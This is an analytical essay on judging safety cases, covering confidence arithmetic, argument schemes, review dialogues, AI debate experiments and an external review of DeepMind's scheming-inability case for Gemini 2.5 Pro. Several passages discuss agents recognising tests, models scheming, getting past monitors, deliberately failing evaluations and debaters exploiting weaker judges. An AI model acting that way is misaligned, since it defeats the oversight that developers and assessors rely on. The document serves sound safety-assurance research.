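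One bad answer doesn't prove that a method is worse than unaided judgement, but Graydon and Holloway argue that a worked example can't show that it is better. They want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on the numbers it produces to release a critical system.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's method of December 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from applying arithmetic to unsound arguments. Their new method has four steps:

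1. Assessors check that the argument is logically sound and that the developers have dealt with every defeater, without using any numbers.
2. For each piece of evidence, they estimate the probability of the useful claim given the measured claim, and multiply it by their confidence in the side-claim.
3. For each argument step with several subclaims, they decide how the subclaims are related and choose a formula to match.
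4. They multiply the result by their confidence in that step's side-claim, adjust it if they can justify doing so, and repeat the process up to the top claim.

To choose a formula, the assessor pictures all the ways the parent claim could be false as an area and asks how much of it each subclaim removes. If a test and a code analysis each address the whole area independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts about each. If each subclaim covers a separate part of the area, confidence in the parent claim is the average of the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by the importance of its part. If each subclaim depends on the ones before it, the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities.

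The table applies the formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims are related | Formula | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 (conditional probabilities) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part | Average | 0.85 |
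| One removes all the doubts that the others do | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Independent support for the same claim | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The same three estimates give an overall doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, depending on the formula. The choice of formula can therefore matter far more than how carefully the estimates are made, and assessors who disagree about how the subclaims are related will get very different results. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several formulas when the relationship is unclear, and investigating further if the choice matters.

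### Whether the new method avoids the failures

The method does fix the problem with the list of hazards. If confidence in the combined subclaims is 90%, multiplying it by 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%, and multiplying it by 0.01% confidence gives 0.009%.

The average can still be high when one subclaim is weak. With 19 subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.1, the equally weighted average is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that an assessor would never have judged the weak subclaim true, so the argument would have failed the check for soundness. This answer works for a confidence of 0.1 but is less reassuring for 0.7, which an assessor might accept. The assessor would have to notice the 0.7 among the individual subclaims, because it lowers the average only from 0.99 to 0.98.

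They call the example of splitting a subclaim contrived, because the parts of a real argument are rarely arbitrary and a tenth of a test campaign justifies less confidence than the whole. Explicit weights also solve the problem, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the old one.

A deeper problem with averaging over hazards is that it can overstate confidence in the top claim. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. But if the top claim, like the one for the insulin pump, requires the makers to have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, it is false if any subclaim is false, so its probability can't exceed 80%. An average is right when only one of the cases will arise.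 For instance, if 60% of the agent's tasks are merges and 40% are address corrections, the average gives the probability that the next task goes well.

The formula for independent support can count the prior twice. The easy test tasks raised the probability of C from 0.75 to 0.83. If a second, independent piece of evidence is equally weak, Bayes' rule gives 0.88 for the two together, but the formula gives 0.97 because each 0.83 already includes the prior of 0.75. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to weigh evidence with confirmation measures before using it, which might exclude evidence this weak. For the realistic tasks and the report on the access controls, which are stronger and start from a prior of 0.5, both calculations give 0.98.

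Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim can also lower the result too much. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from code analysis to get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two are independent enough, which leaves 89.5%, less than the confidence from testing alone. Even if the two overlapped completely, testing would still justify 95%, so the combined confidence should be about 99%.

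The method therefore avoids some of the failures but introduces a few new ones. Graydon and Holloway's objection to the earlier proposals also applies to it, because Bloomfield and Rushby support it with derivations and small examples rather than a trial with real assessors.

### An AI safety case about cyberattacks

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the older rules to an AI safety case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They started from a published template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The template allows that the model might enable some new kind of attack, which the developer would then have to notice and respond to.

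Barrett and colleagues worked through a part of the case which claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims: that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within five more, and that the company shuts the model down within one day after that. They made up confidence figures for the evidence and side-claims, seven in all, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9. The product rule gave 0.17 for the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. (They state that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims, but it doesn't.)

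To reach 95% by either rule, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such a high figure for claims about future attacks or about whether executives would shut down a profitable model. The full safety case is also much larger, so its parts would need even higher figures.

Bloomfield and Rushby reassessed this example with their new method and concluded that multiplying was exactly right, because each of the three stages depends on the one before. Their figure is 0.22 because they leave out one side-claim. A better formula does not make this argument strong, and it shouldn't, because the plan has three doubtful stages that must all succeed.

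The next difficulty is where to get the numbers. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. In calculating the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

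They tested the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning that they matched more closely how often the events happened. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular question, by giving every question a probability equal to the overall share of events that happen. The copies tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

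The procedure then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to be sustained. Seven were rated between 62% and 73% likely, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay secret and that developers have incentives not to shut models down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the fine-tuning used to test its abilities, was rated 19% likely. Over ten runs, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

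Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because outsiders could reproduce the figures. But 50 copies of one model have the same training data and probably make the same mistakes, whatever roles they are given. The procedure also gives more weight to copies that don't change their answers, whether or not those answers are right. It seems useful for starting a discussion among human experts, which is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend for now.

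They also propose an order for dealing with defeaters. Developers should begin with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes. They rank the rest with a score:

(probability that the defeater is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

Each term can have its own weight. With equal weights, the doubt that attacks may go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The developers should therefore investigate detection first.

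Adding the gain in confidence to the defeater's probability makes the gain almost irrelevant to the ranking, because it is so much smaller. At equal effort, a defeater that is 90% likely but makes no difference to the top claim would outrank one that is 30% likely and changes confidence in that claim by 0.5. Barrett and colleagues note the difference in scale and advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying the two terms would be a simpler way to rank trivial defeaters last.

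They conclude that confidence in a complete version of this safety case could easily fall to zero under the older rules, and that the numbers are more useful for comparing arguments than for deciding whether one is good enough. They think a more realistic goal is for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks. Practitioners seem to share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues report that Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

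## How developers and assessors argue a disputed case to a conclusion

When an assessor doubts part of a safety case and the developers reply, the two sides need a way to reach a decision. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) quotes a 2004 British defence standard that called for engineers to challenge a safety case throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute" it, and to document what they found. The quoted passage doesn't specify which questions to ask, who has to prove what, or when to stop.

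### Argument schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument, called argument schemes. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, puts their number at about sixty. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the points where arguments of that pattern tend to fail. A reviewer who recognises the pattern can start from its questions instead of inventing every objection.

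One of the schemes is argument from expert opinion: an expert in some field asserts a claim in that field, so the claim is plausibly true. Safety cases use it whenever an engineer vouches for something. Suppose a critic objects that the database agent recognised its tests. The developers answer that the agent couldn't have told the copied database from the real one, and cite the engineer who made the copy. Walton's six questions apply like this:

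| Critical question | Answer for the engineer |
|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | Very. She has run the company's databases for ten years |
| Is she an expert in the right field? | Partly. The claim is also about what language models notice |
| What exactly did she say? | That the two databases had the same structure and names |
| Is she personally reliable? | She is honest, but she made the copy and may not want to find fault with it |
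| Do other experts agree? | An outside reviewer doesn't |
| What evidence does she have? | She compared the names of the tables, but not the dates on the records |

A reviewer who asked only the first question would accept her statement. The third and sixth questions weaken it most, because she never said that the agent couldn't tell the databases apart, and she didn't check everything it could see.

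Critics can easily ask questions, so the two sides also need to know which ones the developers have to answer. Carneades, the model with standards of proof, divides critical questions into two kinds. The developers must answer some as soon as anyone asks them, such as what evidence the expert had. Others, such as whether the expert is untrustworthy, count only if the critic supplies evidence. This distinction seems right, since otherwise a critic could block any safety case by insinuating that its experts were dishonest.

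### Ten schemes for safety arguments

Yuan and Kelly wrote ten argument schemes for the safety of computer systems, including arguments from lists of hazards, fault trees, formal proofs and backup components. The 40 clean runs fit their "argument from validation testing". Its critical questions are how accurately the test conditions reflect real use, whether the testing is statistically significant, and whether the testers carried it out properly. These questions lead to the familiar objections that the tasks were too easy, that 40 runs can't rule out a harm rate of a few per cent, and that the testers discarded runs that crashed.

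None of the three critical questions directly covers whether the system could tell that it was in a test. A reviewer might think of this under the first question, but the list gives no particular reason to. It was written in 2011 for computer systems in general, and critical questions need updating when the technology changes.

Another of the schemes, argument from historical data, comes from the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, which classed fuel leaks as "Improbable" because service data indicated a past probability between one in a million and one in ten million. Yuan and Kelly match their questions to criticisms in Haddon-Cave's report. They match the question of whether the source is credible to the criticism that the incident database may have missed minor leaks. They match the question of whether other sources agree to the criticism that maintenance staff thought leaks were far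 more frequent, and the question of whether the system has changed to the criticism that engineers had modified the aircraft to refuel in flight.

Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That is possible, but they chose their examples after Haddon-Cave had published the answers. Without those answers, reviewers in 2005 would have had to ask the maintenance staff and take their answer seriously.

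Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, point out that people review safety arguments by hand and that their expertise is expensive. Language models could do some of the questioning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), one model classifies another model's moral argument under a scheme, then rewrites the scheme's generic questions to mention the people and stakes involved, without adding new facts. *TRACE* then records which questions were answered, which were dodged and which defeat the argument, and uses the share answered as a score. The record looks more useful than the score because, as with counting doubts, one dodged question may matter more than ten good answers.

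### Rules for the exchange

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes a three-step exchange in which one side makes a claim, the other challenges it with critical questions, and the first tries to answer them. Safety reviews usually take several rounds. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* gives a fuller set of rules, and software built at the University of York enforces them.

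The developers build the argument, and every statement in it is a commitment that they must defend or withdraw. The reviewers criticise the argument using a fixed set of moves.

| Reviewer's move | Example | Replies open to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Why do clean test runs show that the agent is safe in real work? | Support the claim or withdraw it |
| Yes-or-no question | Did new orders reach the copied database during the tests? | Yes, no, or withdraw the claim |
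| Open question | How did the testers choose the tasks? | Supply the information |
| Counter-argument | The agent recognised the tests | Defend the claim or withdraw it |
| Demand to resolve a conflict | One page calls the copy frozen and another calls it up to date | Withdraw one statement or explain how both can stand |

Reviewers can also make general comments. Before the developers end their turn, they must respond to every criticism, and each branch of the argument must still end in evidence. The software keeps each criticism and the full thread of replies. The review ends when the reviewers accept or reject the argument, or when the developers withdraw it. The participants can also agree on a maximum number of rounds.

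Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion, which stays with one side throughout a trial, from the burden of producing evidence, which can pass back and forth. The York rules place both burdens on the developers. When a reviewer asks "why?", the developers must find more support, but a reviewer who asserts that the agent recognised the tests never has to defend that assertion. This is cautious, but like the rules of Assurance 2.0, it lets a critic with no evidence keep a safety case open. A fairer rule would keep the burden of persuasion on the developers but make them answer an objection only once the critic has given a specific reason that someone could check.

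Two safety engineers and two usability experts tried the latest version of the software. The engineers liked it, and the usability experts gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5. The participants wanted the software to warn them when withdrawing one claim would leave another without support. The trials tested whether people could use the software and did not measure whether it helped them find more flaws or make better decisions.

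*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) describes a system in which users question a computer's plan. The dialogue ends when the planner can't answer, when it has answered every critical question, or when the user has no more questions. A user may have no more questions because they are convinced or because they are tired, so a safety review should record why the reviewer stopped.

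### Five moves about the 40 runs

Under the fairer rule, a dispute about the database agent could go like this:

1. The developers claim that the agent does not delete records without approval (C), and cite the 40 clean runs. They have the burden of persuasion, and the runs are enough to begin with.
2. The reviewer objects that the agent may have recognised the tests, because no new orders reached the copied database while they ran. Anyone can check this, so the developers have to reply.
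3. The developers cite the engineer's statement that the copy was identical to the real database. The reviewer now has to find fault with the statement or drop the objection.
4. The reviewer asks what evidence the engineer had and learns that she never compared the dates. The reviewer also finds that in six runs the agent's notes mention the lack of new orders. The developers have to explain the notes or give up the statement.
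5. The developers withdraw the statement. They feed live orders into the copy, repeat the 40 tasks, and again see no unapproved deletions. The agent's notes no longer mention anything odd about the database.

With the same estimates as before, the probability of C is 0.83 at the start and 0.61 after the fourth move. It rises to 0.78 after the fifth if the assessor ignores the original runs and thinks that 10% of unsafe agents would recognise the new tests.

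The final figure is lower than the first, although the developers now have a better test. The first figure was too high because it did not account for test recognition. The agent might also recognise the new tests without mentioning it in its notes, so the assessor should record that possibility as a residual doubt.

The second move worked because it was specific. If the reviewer had only asked whether the agent might somehow have recognised the tests, the developers wouldn't have known what to fix.

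### Recording challenges and building a counter-case

Goal Structuring Notation gained its arrow and X for challenges in 2021. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the notation. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), by the club's Assurance Case Working Group, links the new symbols to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

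The working group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) says critics should take care to aim at the right part of the diagram. The reviewer's objection in the second move belongs on the line between the runs and C, because the runs were clean. A successful objection to the runs themselves would put an X through them, suggesting that the results were false. The standard also requires more of critics than the York rules do. A claim that challenges part of the argument is incomplete until the critic has supported it with argument and evidence. The developers can challenge it in turn by pointing an arrow at the claim, its evidence or the challenge itself.

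The same group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) works through an argument that a team has used structured brainstorming to identify every threat to a system. A critic finds a threat missing from the list, and the team replies that the threat isn't realistic where the system operates. The critic also argues that structured brainstorming is a bad method, and the team replies that standards recommend it. The first reply answers the objection if the team is right about the environment. The second is much weaker, because a recommended method can still miss threats. Both objections are marked with the same X, so a reader must read the replies to judge how convincingly the team refuted them.

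A critic can build a counter-case, a structured argument against the safety case, instead of attaching objections one at a time. The guidance calls something similar a "return argument" and suggests constructing it separately. The critic first has to choose a top claim. They need evidence of actual harm to argue that "the agent deletes records without approval", but need to show only a serious gap to argue that "the safety case does not establish that the agent never does this". The second claim is usually enough to stop a release.

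The critic then breaks the top claim into subclaims and supports each with evidence, just as the developers did. Before the fifth move, a counter-case about the agent might have had three subclaims: that the copy looked different from the real database, that the agent noticed, and that an agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently in real work. The dates support the first and the agent's notes support the second. The third needs other evidence, such as experiments on similar models.

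A counter-case can also show how several doubts that each look minor add up. Critics have used the method on a safety argument by Google DeepMind. But people who write counter-cases are as prone to confirmation bias as people who write safety cases, so the developers should ask critical questions about the counter-case too.

The working group suggests keeping these exchanges in a side-argument, so the main diagram stays readable and auditors can still see who raised what and how the team resolved it. This is especially useful for a rejected objection, which does not appear in the finished argument, so the next reviewer may raise it again. The working group recommends applying a set of guidewords to every part of the argument to give the process a definite end, but someone still has to justify the claim that the guidewords are complete.

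### When assessors still disagree

Suppose two assessors have followed all five moves. One thinks 10% of unsafe agents would recognise the new tests and puts C at 0.78. The other thinks 53% would and puts C at 0.61.

The developer and the assessor should each write down an estimate and their reasons before they talk. Otherwise the second to speak may drift towards the first, and one opinion will look like two independent ones. Structured methods of expert elicitation include this step. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first answer privately, then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss them. They then answer privately again, and the organiser combines these second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

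Roger Cooke's method, also widely used, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For the agent, these could be about how often earlier models recognised tests. But the organiser may have few such answers, and an expert who understood last year's models may be wrong about this one.

Philosophers disagree about what two equally competent people should do when they reach different conclusions from the same evidence. David Christensen imagines two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. It seems clear that both should become less confident. Christensen and Adam Elga conclude that we should generally move our opinion towards that of a peer who disagrees with us, and Elga argues for giving the peer's opinion the same weight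 as our own.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight rule neglects the original evidence. If one friend calculated correctly and the other didn't, splitting the difference moves the first away from the right answer. The usual reply is that both friends feel sure of their arithmetic, so neither can use that feeling to tell who made the mistake. Another problem is that competent philosophers reject the rule, so by its own standard its supporters should apparently become less confident in it.

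If the two assessors average their figures, they get about 0.70. That makes sense only if they have the same evidence. Suppose instead that both started at 0.5 and reached their figures from independent evidence. Their combined odds would be 3.45 × 1.58, or about 5.5 to 1, a probability of 0.85. This is higher than either assessor's figure because each had evidence in favour of C that the other lacked.

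So assessors should compare their reasons before their numbers. These two would find that they disagree only about how often agents would recognise the new tests. Averaging their numbers would hide that disagreement, but they could investigate it directly, for example by showing similar agents both databases and asking which is the copy.

Splitting the difference is a poor way for assessors and developers to settle a disagreement. Developers want a particular answer, and if assessors always met them halfway, developers could raise the result by starting with a higher figure.

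If the disagreement remains after all this, someone, such as a regulator or a senior assessor inside the company, must decide whether the company may use the agent. The decision doesn't show which assessor was right, so it should state which doubts the decision-maker accepted and what new evidence would reopen the question.

The losing assessor can also record a dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff can formally submit a "differing professional opinion", which the agency has to review. A dissent about the agent would give the 53% estimate and the reasons for it. If records later went missing, investigators would know which assumption to check first.

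### Experiments on dissent and debate

Some psychology and management research suggests that organised disagreement helps. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups of business students analysed a company's strategy. Groups that used a devil's advocate or argued for opposing plans produced better recommendations than groups told to seek consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions, so satisfaction is a poor sign that a review went well. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more and better ideas than people told to play devil's advocate. A company that wants to test a safety case should therefore look for a reviewer who actually doubts it.

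Recent experiments with AI debaters resemble a safety review because someone who knows less has to judge between advocates who know more. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. An assessor who hears only from the developers is in a similar position to that judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, in which copies of GPT-4o argued from reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about unfamiliar scientific topics. Their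 human experiments produced 507 judgements, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
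| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: several judges, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate beat the single adviser by 10 percentage points in the first experiment. The advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream views but only 5 for sceptics, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Debate also gave judges a better sense of how reliable their answers were, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. But always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges' confidence was only slightly informative.

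Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still gave it after hearing a single adviser argue for the wrong one. This is the most worrying result for safety reviews, because fluent developers with a bad safety case could probably mislead an assessor in the same way if the assessor hears nobody else.

The 16-point gain in the second experiment is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges who heard a debate started 10 points below those who heard one adviser. Some of them may have guessed badly the first time. The debate judges' final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their test gives no evidence of this (p = 1.0).

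Language models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Using several AI judges didn't reliably help either. Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic, because models given human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. Given these mixed results, a developer should test a particular model on disputes with known answers before relying on it as a judge.

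### Unequal access, fatigue and persuasion without truth

In these experiments, the two debaters were copies of the same model with the same information. In a safety review, the developers have access to the system, the logs and the people who built it, while an outside critic may have only the safety case. In the agent example, the reviewer could make the fourth move only because they could read the agent's notes, without which the objection would have remained a suspicion.

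In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If that holds for safety reviews, appointing a critic who knows less than the assessor may achieve very little.

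Real reviews are also far longer. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to keep the judges' attention, and the sessions that Rahman and colleagues ran took about 11 minutes. The argument for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system has 509 parts. Neither experiment measured how well people judge after three weeks of debate. Developers could wear down a reviewer by answering every question with another long document, and a critic could wear down developers by raising many objections if they have to answer every one. Limits on length would help, as would dealing with the most serious objections first.

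A false argument can also win a debate. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to win debates before a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes. In their own experiments, some groups of judges discussed a debate before answering. When the judges in a group were similar, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. This is a good reason to choose assessors with different backgrounds and to record their private judgements before they discuss the case, so that a correct minority view is not lost in the discussion.

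## External reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a long critique of a Google DeepMind safety case. The safety case argues that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The review uses Assurance 2.0, confirmation theory and counter-cases, so it gives some idea of how these methods work on a real AI safety case. Stephen Barrett had also led the study that put confidence figures on a cyberattack safety case, and his co-authors on the review include Robin Bloomfield, one of the designers of Assurance 2.0.

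### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) had already described this kind of argument, under the name "scheming inability". The argument starts from the idea that a model can't do harm by scheming unless it can think of scheming as a strategy and carry it out. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published their own version in May 2025. Their top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment "even if it was misaligned", meaning it had goals its developers did not intend.

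The argument has two parts. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth here means being able to get round basic oversight as well as the most skilled humans can. Basic situational awareness means being able to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. The second part is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

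Google DeepMind defends the first part by considering how a model could do severe harm from inside the company. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which restates the argument, lists sabotage of code, research and decisions. DeepMind sets the required level of stealth by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to match those people. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus.

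The second part rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests measure whether a model can pursue a forbidden aim without an overseer noticing, and DeepMind compares the results with human scores. The situational awareness tests mostly measure whether a model notices and changes something in its own setup that prevents it from finishing a task.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each test. It failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness tests, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. It did poorly on three of the five stealth tests but succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, similar to human performance.

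### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, reading the cited literature, weighing the evidence and looking for ways the model could do harm.

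The reviewers also had to fill gaps in the safety case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they took it to mean a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had not specified whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and human supervisors. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

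The reviewers credit their structured method with revealing important concerns, but they also report that they had already written down many of them as doubts after the first reading. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so it may have helped them even then. Still, the later work seems to have developed existing doubts more than it found new ones, and a few early doubts were lost, including the point that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

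The reviewers followed Nancy Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe, which can introduce its own bias. They also complain about departures from their preferred notation, such as evidence attached to a claim without an argument in between. These departures matter mainly when they hide a gap in the reasoning.

### What the tests support

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked the question behind the likelihood ratio, but answered it in words.

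| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

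The tests therefore give moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini behaved during testing, but only weak support to the claims about deployment that the safety case depends on.

One reason is that the awareness tests are much alike. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers conclude that there are only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic situational awareness would still fail each test half the time. If the tests were independent, it would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 tries, but it would fail all three once in eight if there were only three.

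The similarity between the tests also makes Gemini's successes more important. Gemini succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts (42%) at a test that required it to change its configuration to give itself access to more tools. This test appears to be one of the nine, so Gemini can't simply lack the ability that the nine tests share. Its failures on similar tests may have more to do with the details of those tasks.

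A model might also fail because it notices the problem with its setup but is too poor at using tools to fix it. Most of the tests cover only a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds over many sessions through stored memory.

The reviewers give most weight to two of the stealth tests, which measure whether a model can conceal what it has done and whether it can get past an automated monitor. They are less consistent about the two on which Gemini performed like a person. When weighing the evidence, they say these results reveal little about stealth, because persuasion or speed could explain them. In one of their counter-cases, they count the same results as weak evidence against DeepMind's argument.

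They also overstate one objection. They describe the deployed system as having eleven components and label the language model as the only one that DeepMind tested. But *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model was tested with extra software that prompted it to reason step by step and reflect, and in some tests it also had tools. A fairer objection is that real deployments may give the model different tools, memory and information.

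The two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". They left the numbers out of the main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and people mainly disagreed about whether the tests measured the right thing. They recommend the exercise to other reviewers who have time for it. Their experience fits the view that confirmation measures are better for finding a questionable assumption than for producing a score. For example, the discovery that nine tests share one pattern is much more useful to DeepMind than the word "weak".

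### The objection to "or"

The reviewers criticise DeepMind for arguing that Gemini lacks stealth *or* situational awareness, and recommend replacing "or" with "and". DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both.

As a point of logic, this is a mistake. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it:

severe harm → stealth and awareness

no stealth, or no awareness → no severe harm

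The second line follows from the first. The reviewers' actual objection is that a model with only one of the abilities could still do severe harm. For example, a model with stealth might not need to work out where it is running if staff had put that information in its instructions. This objection is reasonable, but it applies to the first line. A follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, words the claim as the model not having both abilities, which is logically the same as DeepMind's "or".

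Changing to "and" would also fail to cover some of the reviewers' own scenarios. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent broad permissions, a colleague approves a faulty change, and Google's cloud service goes down. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this outage, so showing that it lacked both would not rule the scenario out.

The guidance the reviewers follow discourages "or" arguments for a different reason, which is that one subclaim often doesn't provide enough confidence by itself. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that Gemini lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness. If the two are independent, there is a 96% chance that it lacks at least one, compared with a 64% chance that it lacks both. The second subclaim therefore helps DeepMind's argument, but only if the two don't share a weakness. These two do, because a model that deliberately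 did badly in tests could fail both the stealth tests and the awareness tests.

### Whether accidents are counterexamples

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

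Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers require for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike incident meets their definition.

The CrowdStrike accident refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It is a weaker objection to the argument that takes up most of DeepMind's paper, which concerns harm through scheming. People make enormous numbers of software changes, and we can't infer from one disastrous accident among them how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. The accident still weakens the comparison with employees, because DeepMind used the record of human oversight to infer how much stealth a model would need, and that record includes severe harm caused without any stealth.

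The reviewers also understood that DeepMind had deliberately made its top claim broad, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If DeepMind meant this, CrowdStrike is a direct counterexample, and the argument depends as much on human control of the model as on the model's inability.

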